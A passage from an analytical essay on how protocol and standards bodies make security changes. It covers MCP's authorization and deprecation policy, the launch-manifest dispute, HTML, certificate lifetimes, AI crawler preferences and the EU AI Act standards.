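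The non-profit Let's Encrypt began issuing free certificates automatically in late 2015, the US government required all federal websites to support HTTPS by the end of 2016, and in July 2018 Google's Chrome browser began labelling every unencrypted page "Not secure". Let's Encrypt reported, using Firefox data, that the encrypted share of page loads rose from 58% in June 2017 to 81% in February 2020. These three changes came too close together to separate their effects, though the mandate probably did little by itself because federal websites are such a small part of the web.

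HTTPS only partly fits the numerical example. Browsers had supported encryption since the 1990s, so a website's visitors were safer as soon as it switched, whatever other sites did. The difficulty was that the site's owner paid for the switch while visitors got most of the benefit. The benefits of some other upgrades depended more on what everyone else did.

| Upgrade | Standard published | Adoption | Main obstacle |
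|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS, encrypted web pages | 2000 | Half of the most popular sites by default in 2017 | Cost and difficulty of certificates |
| IPv6, a larger supply of internet addresses | 1998 | About 50% of users in October 2026 | It does not work directly with the old system, so early adopters had to run both |
| DNSSEC, signed domain name records | 2005 | Under 10% in October 2026 | A signature helps only if other people's software checks it |
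| RPKI, signed claims about which network holds an address | 2012 | Reached about 50% only recently | Coordination between network operators |

### MCP's login rules

MCP's first version, in November 2024, had no standard way for a server to check who was calling it or what they were allowed to do. This mattered less while most servers ran on the user's own computer, but became a serious gap once companies offered servers over the internet. The maintainers have revised the authorization rules in every version since.

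| Version | What changed for login and authorization |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Optional support for OAuth, a standard that lets software use someone's account without their password |
| June 2025 | MCP servers treated as separate from the services that handle logins |
| November 2025 | New preferred way for an agent's software to identify itself, with the old way kept as a fallback |
| July 2026 | Old way deprecated, and new checks on which login service has answered |

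The older method, Dynamic Client Registration, lets an agent's software register itself with a service it has never dealt with. It required more security expertise than many server developers had. Zhou and colleagues, cited by Bucknall and colleagues, tested real remote servers that had logins and found that 96.6% handled this registration in a flawed way. Under the replacement, the software's maker publishes a description of the software at a web address the maker controls, and the login service reads the description there.

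The maintainers took eight months to introduce a better method, but removing the old one will take much longer. Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026) allows its removal in the first version released on or after 28 July 2027. On the project's new schedule, that version is due on 28 September 2027, 30 months after the old method entered the protocol. By contrast, the maintainers added a way to send several requests in one batch in March 2025 and deleted it in June without a notice period. Presumably few developers had come to depend on it.

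The need for compatibility also seems to have weakened one of the July checks. Software that uses several login services can be tricked into confusing one with another. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) requires software to verify a service's identifier only when the service supplies one, and recommends but does not require that services do so. The protection is therefore incomplete when a service omits its identifier, although McCaffrey (2026), in *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*, wrote that the protocol now prevents this whole class of attack by making software verify which service replied. MCP's maintainers may have had little choice, because other companies run most of these services.

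### The launch check that MCP did without

The OX Security dispute concerned how applications start local servers, so a better login would not have settled it. The disputed fix would have let applications launch only verified servers that came with a manifest, a file describing the program, instead of running whatever command was in the settings. It would have required every developer of a local server to publish a manifest and every application to enforce the rule.

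The work seems manageable. If 10,000 authors each needed two hours, that would be 20,000 hours, or about ten people working for a year, and coding agents could do much of it. Abandoned servers are harder to deal with, because nobody is left to publish their manifests and people still download some of them in large numbers.

Anthropic replied that an attack required the user's explicit permission to change the settings, according to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain attacks*. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* adds that a malicious local server can already run code on the machine because the user has started it. This is a good answer when the user chooses the server, but a weaker one when an application lets somebody else supply the command, which is how OX Security first found the problem. The researchers also objected that "developers are not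 security engineers" and could not all be expected to add the safeguard themselves.

This fix was more disruptive than the removal of sessions because of a technical difference. A server can accept both old and new kinds of request, so software that used sessions can keep working for years. A launch check can't make the manifest optional, because an attacker will then leave it out. The maintainers could have begun with a warning, as browsers did for unencrypted pages, and set a later date for refusing to launch.

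In August 2026, the Model Context Protocol project announced plans to let local servers use the same message transport as remote ones. This may be another chance to introduce a manifest. If authors have to update their servers for the change anyway, adding a manifest at the same time would take little extra work. The announcement did not include a launch check.

### A policy for removing features

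The maintainers used to call one feature "deprecated" and another "soft-deprecated", and developers could not tell whether the words meant different things or when either feature would disappear. *Specification Feature Lifecycle and Deprecation Policy* (Delimarsky, 2026) replaced these labels with three states: active, deprecated and removed. A deprecated feature still works, but new software should avoid it. The main development kits must mark it as deprecated in their code, and should warn developers whose programs use it.

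The twelve-month minimum starts when a version that marks the feature as deprecated comes out. Once the twelve months have passed, the core maintainers may remove the feature without a new proposal or leave it in place indefinitely. They have not yet removed anything under the policy.

The maintainers introduced this policy in the July release but didn't apply it to that release's largest changes. They removed sessions, the opening handshake and several smaller features outright, including a notification they had added only in November 2025. Developers had known since December about the plan to drop sessions, but had no guaranteed period in which the new version would support both designs.

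Even some official dates conflict. In its release post, the Model Context Protocol project promised a "year-long offramp" for an older way of connecting to remote servers, which it had called deprecated since March 2025. Its list of deprecated features allows removal three months after the policy's adoption. The maintainers could therefore drop the older method in the March 2027 release, four months before the promised year ends.

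The core maintainers can shorten the twelve months to 90 days for an active security risk if someone has published an advisory or documented real attacks, and if there is no way to fix the problem while keeping the feature. But the 90 days also start with a release, and the maintainers can only remove the feature in a later one. If researchers found such a flaw in April 2027, the maintainers would normally deprecate the feature in September and remove it in March 2028. To act much sooner, they would need to publish an extra release. They could remove automatic registration faster because it is already deprecated, but it probably doesn't qualify for the 90-day period because careful developers can implement it safely.

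### Old versions and what is known of migration

Removing a feature from the latest version doesn't remove it from the software people already run. The policy sets no date for developers to stop supporting earlier versions, and leaves that to each development kit. The Model Context Protocol project promised fixes for the old TypeScript kit for at least six months after its successor shipped, or until about the end of January 2027. The old Python kit still gets critical and security fixes, with no announced end date. The Ruby kit supports all five versions of the protocol, back to November 2024, according to Model Context Protocol's *Protocol Versions*.

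This long support spares users from sudden failures. GitLab's *MCP Server* describes an early example, in which some clients could not connect to GitLab's server because they didn't recognize the June 2025 version. But supporting old versions means maintaining old code, and software that still follows the November 2025 rules doesn't have to make the July 2026 security checks. At a meeting in March 2026, large companies that use MCP told the maintainers that supporting past versions forever was "corrosive tech debt".

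Several large operators moved to the July version quickly. GitHub stopped storing sessions, which eliminated a database write per new connection and a database read per request, and it kept older clients working. Cloudflare reported that most existing clients reconnected without changes to their settings. The Agentic AI Foundation's *The Ecosystem Responds to Stateless MCP* concludes from such cases that the ecosystem adopted the new version "almost immediately". But its examples are mostly companies that sell or host MCP software, and it doesn't report what share of all servers or traffic moved. On release day, support was still coming to Anthropic's own Claude products.

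These companies also had an unusually good reason to hurry, because dropping sessions immediately made their servers cheaper to run. Their speed is weak evidence of how fast developers would adopt a change that costs them money and mainly protects others. Putting both kinds of change in one release helps, as in the July version, which combined stricter login rules with the cheaper design.

### Whether concentrated authority helps security

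MCP's small leadership can settle breaking changes much faster than an open consensus body. It deprecated automatic registration 16 months after introducing it. The IETF published the first version of TLS, the encryption protocol behind HTTPS, in 1999 and formally deprecated that version only in 2021. This comparison somewhat overstates MCP's advantage, because the first version of TLS worked well for years, while automatic registration caused problems almost immediately. But ARPANET's switch in 1983 also suggests that a single authority can get a disruptive change adopted while a network is small.

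The web's history suggests that authority over the specification matters less than control over the software people use. The IETF had finished the HTTPS standard by 2000, so a faster standards body would have done little to shorten the long wait for adoption. Adoption grew quickly once certificates were free and browsers, which the IETF has never controlled, warned their users. The companies that employ MCP's maintainers also make many of the applications that connect to MCP servers, including Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. These companies could warn users about unverified servers, or refuse to connect to them, without changing the protocol.

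The same companies could also neglect protections they don't want. Removing sessions cut costs for large hosts, and the stricter login rules suit the corporate customers McCaffrey's article addresses. A launch check would have given application makers extra work and more support requests, while much of the benefit would have gone to users of smaller, less careful applications. The maintainers made the first two changes but did not adopt the launch check, as one would expect if their employers' interests decided the matter.

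An impartial engineer might have made the same choices, though, because old software could keep working without sessions but not with an effective launch check. Three decisions are too few to tell these explanations apart. A fairer test would list every security proposal since 2025, whom it would have burdened, and what happened to it. If the maintainers regularly rejected proposals that burdened their employers but accepted equally disruptive ones that did not, neglect would be the better explanation. The list could start with their recorded votes, but it would also need to include proposals that never found a sponsor.

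So far the group has acted quickly when better security also suited its members' businesses. There is very little evidence of what it does when the two conflict.

### Measuring a security deficit

Bucknall and colleagues argue that the conditions for a lasting security deficit exist in MCP, but they do not measure one. Such a deficit would be a gap between the protection the specification offers and the protection running software actually has. Zhou and colleagues come closest to measuring one, but their finding covers only servers with logins and can't show whether the problem is growing or shrinking.

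Researchers could repeat that test every six months on a random sample of servers, giving more weight to the most widely used ones. For each server, they would record the protocol version, whether it requires a login, and which known flaws remain. They would also need to measure how long half of the affected servers take to receive a fix. If the share with registration flaws fell from 97% to 30% within a year of the old method's deprecation, lock-in would look like a minor problem. If it stayed near 90% while the number of servers doubled, the deficit would be growing, and removing it would take more work.

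Companies that handle a lot of MCP traffic, such as GitHub and Cloudflare, could publish the share that still uses older protocol versions each month. Every request under the July rules states its version, so they could calculate this share without revealing what anyone's agent was doing. Download counts can't measure it because automated systems download the same kit repeatedly and because, in the TypeScript and Go kits, a server that upgrades doesn't start using the July version over the web until its developer chooses to.

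## When participants go around the slow tier

A participant who loses an argument in the slow tier, or gets tired of waiting for a decision, can sometimes go ahead anyway. This is called bypass, and it requires power that the slow tier doesn't control. The participant may have users who already depend on another design, a product that everyone else has to stay compatible with, or the authority to change the law.

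### OSI and the network people already used

Governments preferred the OSI protocol family to TCP/IP, and it had official support for most of its life. ISO started the work in 1977 and published OSI's basic model in 1984, a year after ARPANET had switched to TCP/IP. In 1988 the US government adopted a purchasing rule that, from August 1990, required federal agencies to ask for OSI when they bought network equipment. Many agencies bought equipment that could run OSI but kept using TCP/IP, which already connected them to the people they wanted to reach. The government dropped the requirement in 1995.

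Users could bypass the rule without organizing because it covered what agencies bought, while users decided what to run. Bucknall and colleagues also blame OSI's complexity. ISO's committees had to reconcile so many competing interests that vendors struggled to build products that worked together. A few parts of OSI survived, including X.509, the format of the certificates that websites use today.

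The IETF had succeeded by going around a slow tier, but it soon needed procedures of its own and became a slow tier itself. In June 1992 the board that oversaw it, worried that internet addresses would run out, proposed building the next version of the internet protocol on a part of OSI. Engineers who felt that the board had bypassed them revolted at the IETF's July meeting, and the board backed down. The IETF then began using committees drawn by lot to choose its leaders, as it still does.

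### How browser makers took over HTML

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) was responsible for HTML, the language of web pages, but by 2004 it was putting its effort into XHTML 2, a successor that would not have worked with existing pages. At a W3C workshop that June, Mozilla and Opera proposed extending HTML instead, and lost a vote 14 to 8.

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| June 2004 | Two days after the workshop, people from Apple, Mozilla and Opera announce their own group, WHATWG |
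| October 2006 | Tim Berners-Lee, W3C's director, concedes that moving the web to the stricter language all at once has not worked |
| 2007 | W3C starts a new HTML group, which adopts WHATWG's draft as its starting point |
| 2009 | W3C announces the end of work on XHTML 2 |
| 2012 | The two groups part ways and maintain separate versions |
| October 2014 | W3C publishes HTML5 as a finished standard |
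| May 2019 | W3C agrees to stop publishing its own version and leaves HTML to WHATWG |

In 2004 these companies could not impose anything, because Microsoft had not joined them and its Internet Explorer had more than 90% of users. Their advantage was that a browser could add WHATWG's features one at a time without breaking old pages, while XHTML 2 required website authors to start again. It took them almost three years to bring W3C back to HTML.

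The seven years of separate versions after 2012 were harder to defend. W3C copied much of WHATWG's text and changed some of it, so a developer could find two official answers to the same question. Browser engineers generally followed WHATWG, which updated its text continuously. Under the 2019 agreement, W3C's members can review and endorse snapshots of that text, which means they ratify a document that browsers already follow. W3C endorsed the first snapshot in January 2021.

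W3C's other members lost the most from the change. A university or disability organization that belongs to W3C can file a formal objection, which W3C must answer. Anyone can propose a change at WHATWG, but Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla make up its steering group, and a new feature normally needs support from at least two browser makers. In one dispute, WHATWG dropped "longdesc", an attribute that links an image to a detailed description for blind readers, partly because websites often used it wrongly. Accessibility specialists persuaded W3C to publish it as a separate extension in 2015, but the HTML standard still tells authors not to use it.

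WHATWG replies that a feature no browser builds helps nobody, and XHTML 2 is good evidence for that. But the argument supports giving browser makers a veto over new features more than it supports letting them decide which features to remove.

### A failed vote on certificates, then a deadline from Apple

The CA/Browser Forum sets rules for the certificates used in HTTPS. Its voting members are companies that issue certificates and companies that make browsers and similar software. A rule needs two-thirds of the votes cast by issuers and more than half of those cast by browser makers. Browser makers have long wanted certificates to expire sooner, because that limits how long a stolen key or an outdated record of who owns a site can do harm. Frequent renewal burdens website operators, who are the issuers' customers.

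| Date | Decision | Issuers' votes | Browser makers' votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | Google's proposal to cut the maximum lifetime from 825 days to about 13 months fails | 11 for, 20 against | 7 for, 0 against |
| February 2020 | Apple announces that it will reject new certificates longer than 398 days from 1 September | No vote | No vote |
| July 2020 | The forum writes the 398-day limit into its own rules | Passed | Passed |
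| April 2025 | The forum approves a staged reduction to 47 days | 25 for, 0 against, 5 abstentions | 4 for, 0 against |

Apple did not need anyone's consent to impose the limit. A shop whose certificate fails on iPhones loses customers at once, so issuers could no longer sell longer certificates to ordinary websites. Google and Mozilla adopted the limit too, but Apple's announcement would probably have been enough. By July, the forum was deciding whether to make its written rules match what its members already had to do.

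The 2025 vote limited certificates to 200 days from March 2026, 100 from March 2027 and 47 from March 2029. Issuers had more reason to accept shorter limits than in 2019, because software that renews certificates automatically had become common, several issuers were selling it, and the schedule gave everyone almost four years. But Google had said in 2023 that it intended to bring in a 90-day limit, either through the forum or through its own requirements for Chrome. Issuers could therefore expect a shorter limit even if they voted no, so we can't tell from the vote how many were persuaded.

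Website operators have no vote in the forum. In 2019 the issuers spoke for them, if only to keep their customers happy. A hospital with 500 certificates needs about 460 renewals a year under a 398-day limit and nearly 3,900 under a 47-day limit. Software can handle these renewals for ordinary web servers, but some medical devices and old equipment need a person to install each certificate.

### Preferences for AI crawlers

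Website owners have long used a robots.txt file to tell crawlers, the programs that copy pages for search engines and AI companies, which pages to leave alone. The file has no agreed way to permit search but refuse AI training. The IETF chartered the AIPREF working group on 7 January 2025 to create one. According to the group's history in the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*, two specifications were due by 31 August that year.

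For a while the group seemed likely to finish nearly on time. A small design team met in London that summer and came away thinking consensus was close. According to a participant's account from Open Future (2026), a European digital policy organization, the team had rushed its discussion of the hardest question, which was what to do about content that an AI system uses after its training. Two positions on it had proved irreconcilable, and the editors had kept a broad category for such uses in the draft.

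The objections came back when the chairs issued a last call in September. The chairs describe the most important one in the IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025): AI is a technique, so refusing "AI" is a bit like refusing to let anyone process a page with the Python programming language. Search engines use AI at many stages, so a publisher who refused it might accidentally disappear from search results. The group started again with categories based on what people do with the content.

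Others went ahead that same month. On 10 September a coalition that included Reddit, Yahoo and Medium launched Really Simple Licensing, which lets a site state its price or other terms for AI use. On 23 September the IETF moved both of AIPREF's deadlines to August 2026. The next day Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of websites, published its own signals for search, AI training and "AI input", which means using a page to answer a user's question. It added them to the robots.txt files it manages for 3.8 million domains, allowing search and refusing training.

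Cloudflare can also block a crawler that ignores a site's wishes, which the IETF cannot do. AIPREF's charter excludes technical enforcement, and its draft lets each recipient decide whether to follow a preference. But Cloudflare has little leverage over Google, because a site that blocks Google's main crawler drops out of Google's search results.

AIPREF had still not finished a year later. According to the minutes of the IETF's March 2026 meeting (IETF, 2026), Mark Nottingham, one of the group's chairs, reported that it had removed many contentious terms and that it made progress at special meetings but little between them. The draft *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) has only two categories, AI training and search, and includes a warning that its contents do not reflect consensus. It is dated 19 August, so the group almost certainly missed the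 second deadline too.

The draft's definition of search excludes summaries, but the draft has no category for content that an AI system uses to answer questions. This is the most disputed use, and the group could not agree on it. For now, a private company, Cloudflare, has supplied the vocabulary for it with its "AI input" signal.

The vocabularies also use different labels for training. The IETF's is "train-ai" and Cloudflare's is "ai-train". A program that follows the draft must ignore labels it doesn't recognize, so if Cloudflare's label appeared among the preferences it was reading, it would treat the site as having expressed no preference about training. Keller and Thomson allow other formats to map their terms onto the IETF's categories, which would fix this case, but the IETF has no category that corresponds to "AI input".

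A large publisher can negotiate a license and have its engineers publish every kind of signal, but someone with a small recipe site has to guess which signals the crawlers read.

### Late standards for the EU's AI Act

The AI Act states what high-risk systems must achieve and leaves much of the technical detail to European standards. If the Commission accepts a standard and lists it in the EU's official journal, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the parts of the law it covers. Two private associations of national standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write these standards in a joint committee. The committee missed both the Commission's original deadline of April 2025 and the extended deadline of August, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

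The Commission could bypass the standards process, because EU law increasingly lets it write "common specifications" when standards are missing or inadequate. In April 2025 a Commission spokesperson said it might consider "alternative solutions" if the AI standards were late, as Kroet reported in *EU Commission ready to step in if AI standards delayed* (2025).

A draft normally goes from a working group to a public Enquiry, in which national bodies vote and other interested parties can comment. After revisions, the national bodies decide in a Formal Vote. In mid-October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which supervise all their committees, made two changes to this process for the AI standards. A draft that passed its Enquiry could skip the Formal Vote, and a small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts before the working groups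 saw them for final comments. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the changes as exceptional and temporary measures, intended to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

Within days, several of the people leading the drafting asked the boards to restore the consensus process, arguing that handing drafts to handpicked experts broke the organizations' own rules, according to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025). The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps produce, reports that the committee's chair then prepared an implementation plan for the measures that was meant to take such concerns into account.

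CEN and CENELEC answered that the Enquiry would remain open to everyone. It would, but if a draft skipped the Formal Vote, any comments from the Enquiry would be held until the standard's next version. A trade union could point out a gap in the standard on bias, and the text could still gain legal effect unchanged. The small drafting group is easier to defend because working groups and the public would still see its text, although people who comment on a finished draft usually have less influence than those who write it.

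Outsiders can't easily check whom the measures left out. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, had already complained to the EU's ombudsman that a few large companies dominated AI standard-setting. According to the European Commission's answer to the ombudsman, the group had asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations, and the department responsible replied that it held no documents showing them. If the complaint is right, the process the objectors wanted to restore was already much less open than its rules suggest.

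The first AI Act standard, which covers quality management, did not use the shortcut. Its working group had agreed on the text unanimously on 14 October 2025, the day the boards began their meeting.

| Date | Step for the quality management standard, EN 18286 |
|---|---|
| 14 October 2025 | Working group agrees on the draft |
| 22 January 2026 | Public Enquiry closes |
| 11 June 2026 | Formal Vote closes |
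| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt the standard |
| 14 October 2026 | Standard gains legal effect under the AI Act |

A Formal Vote usually takes about two months, so skipping it would have saved perhaps a sixth of that year, plus some of the time spent on comments. The drafts furthest behind were not yet ready for an Enquiry, so a shorter final stage would not have helped them. According to ETUC, the Commission attributed the delays largely to a shortage of technical expertise at the committee's November 2025 meeting. By October 2026, EN 18286 was the only requested standard that the EU had listed.

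The Enquiry for the risk management standard ran until the end of July 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*. If the standard takes as long after the Enquiry as EN 18286 did, it will gain legal effect around April 2027.

That would have been too late for the original law, which set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the rules on most high-risk systems, so legislators postponed the rules. The Council gave its final approval on 29 June, according to the Council of the European Union's *Voting result* (2026), and the amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028.

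The extra time lets the committee do its work properly, but the delay can harm people the law was supposed to protect. The AI Act generally doesn't cover high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin, unless their makers change them significantly. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, warned that hiring software sold before December 2027 could stay outside it indefinitely, as Soares reported in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (2026). Job applicants, who had no vote in the standards committee, may therefore lack the law's protection.

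CEN-CENELEC's *Improving the EN Development Process* makes one part of the exceptional package, publication without a Formal Vote, the default for all European standards from early 2027. The permanent rule is stricter than the 2025 version because a committee must consider every comment before publication and hold a Formal Vote if it makes technical changes. In principle, this answers the most serious objection, but it also gives a busy committee a reason to put off technical changes that would require another vote.

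### When bypass led to ratification

| Case | What the bypassing side had | What the slow tier did | Time it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP/IP | Users on a working network | US government dropped its OSI requirement | 12 years from ARPANET's switch |
| HTML | Browsers and compatibility with old pages | W3C adopted WHATWG's draft, then gave up its own version | 3 years, then 12 more |
| Certificates | A browser that websites could not afford to lose | Forum adopted Apple's limit | 5 months |
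| AI crawler signals | Cloudflare's network, publishers' content | No agreed standard by 19 August 2026 | 11 months without a decision |
| AI Act standards | Authority over procedure and the law | Made a stricter form of the shortcut permanent | About 15 months |

The certificate forum could ratify Apple's decision quickly because the decision was a single number. Members disagreed about whether the number was wise, but they all knew what it meant. W3C needed longer to ratify HTML because the specification was long, with thousands of details, and W3C first had to abandon its own plan for the language.

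No single company has enough power to set a standard for crawlers alone. Cloudflare can publish signals for millions of sites, but Google, OpenAI and others decide how their crawlers respond to them. If Google announced that it would obey one set of labels, most publishers would probably adopt that set within months, and the AIPREF working group could then ratify it. Until a company makes that commitment, each new signal adds to the confusion the group was supposed to end.

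### Whether the threat makes deliberation faster

Some people see an advantage in members being able to leave, because it gives the slow tier a reason to decide when it might otherwise debate forever. Google's and Apple's plans for shorter certificates probably helped produce the 2025 agreement. The issuers benefited too, because the schedule negotiated in the forum gave them until 2029. The threat of common specifications had a similar effect on Europe's standards bodies. In November 2026 CEN-CENELEC announced a new kind of document, the European Agile Specification, for cases where an ordinary standard would take too long. KAN, a German body that represents workplace safety in standardization, links the plan to the Commission's wish for faster procedures in *European Agile Specification*.

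But a threat helps mainly when members understand a proposal and some refuse it. AIPREF's members did not know how to define the categories, and they could not learn how from competing signals outside the group. The European committee was short of experts, and pressure changed its process for approving drafts much sooner than it led to any drafts.

The more serious reply is that only large firms can make a credible threat, so the slow tier handles their questions quickly and leaves everyone else's waiting. The history of HTML is a partial exception, because Opera, a small company, and Mozilla, a non-profit, changed W3C's course. Universities did much the same to OSI, although public money had paid for their network. Small participants can apparently succeed if their design works with what people already have, but they have to persuade users one at a time, whereas Apple needed only an announcement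 and six months' notice.

Small participants can also act together, as the publishers behind Really Simple Licensing are trying to do. They threaten to withhold their content. That threat is convincing from Reddit, whose users' discussions AI companies have paid to license, but much less so from a local newspaper that depends on search engines for its readers.

For agent protocols, the makers of the most popular applications, such as ChatGPT, are in Apple's position. They could impose a launch manifest on MCP servers by announcing a date after which they would require one, while a developer with one server would need a sponsor just to get the idea reviewed.
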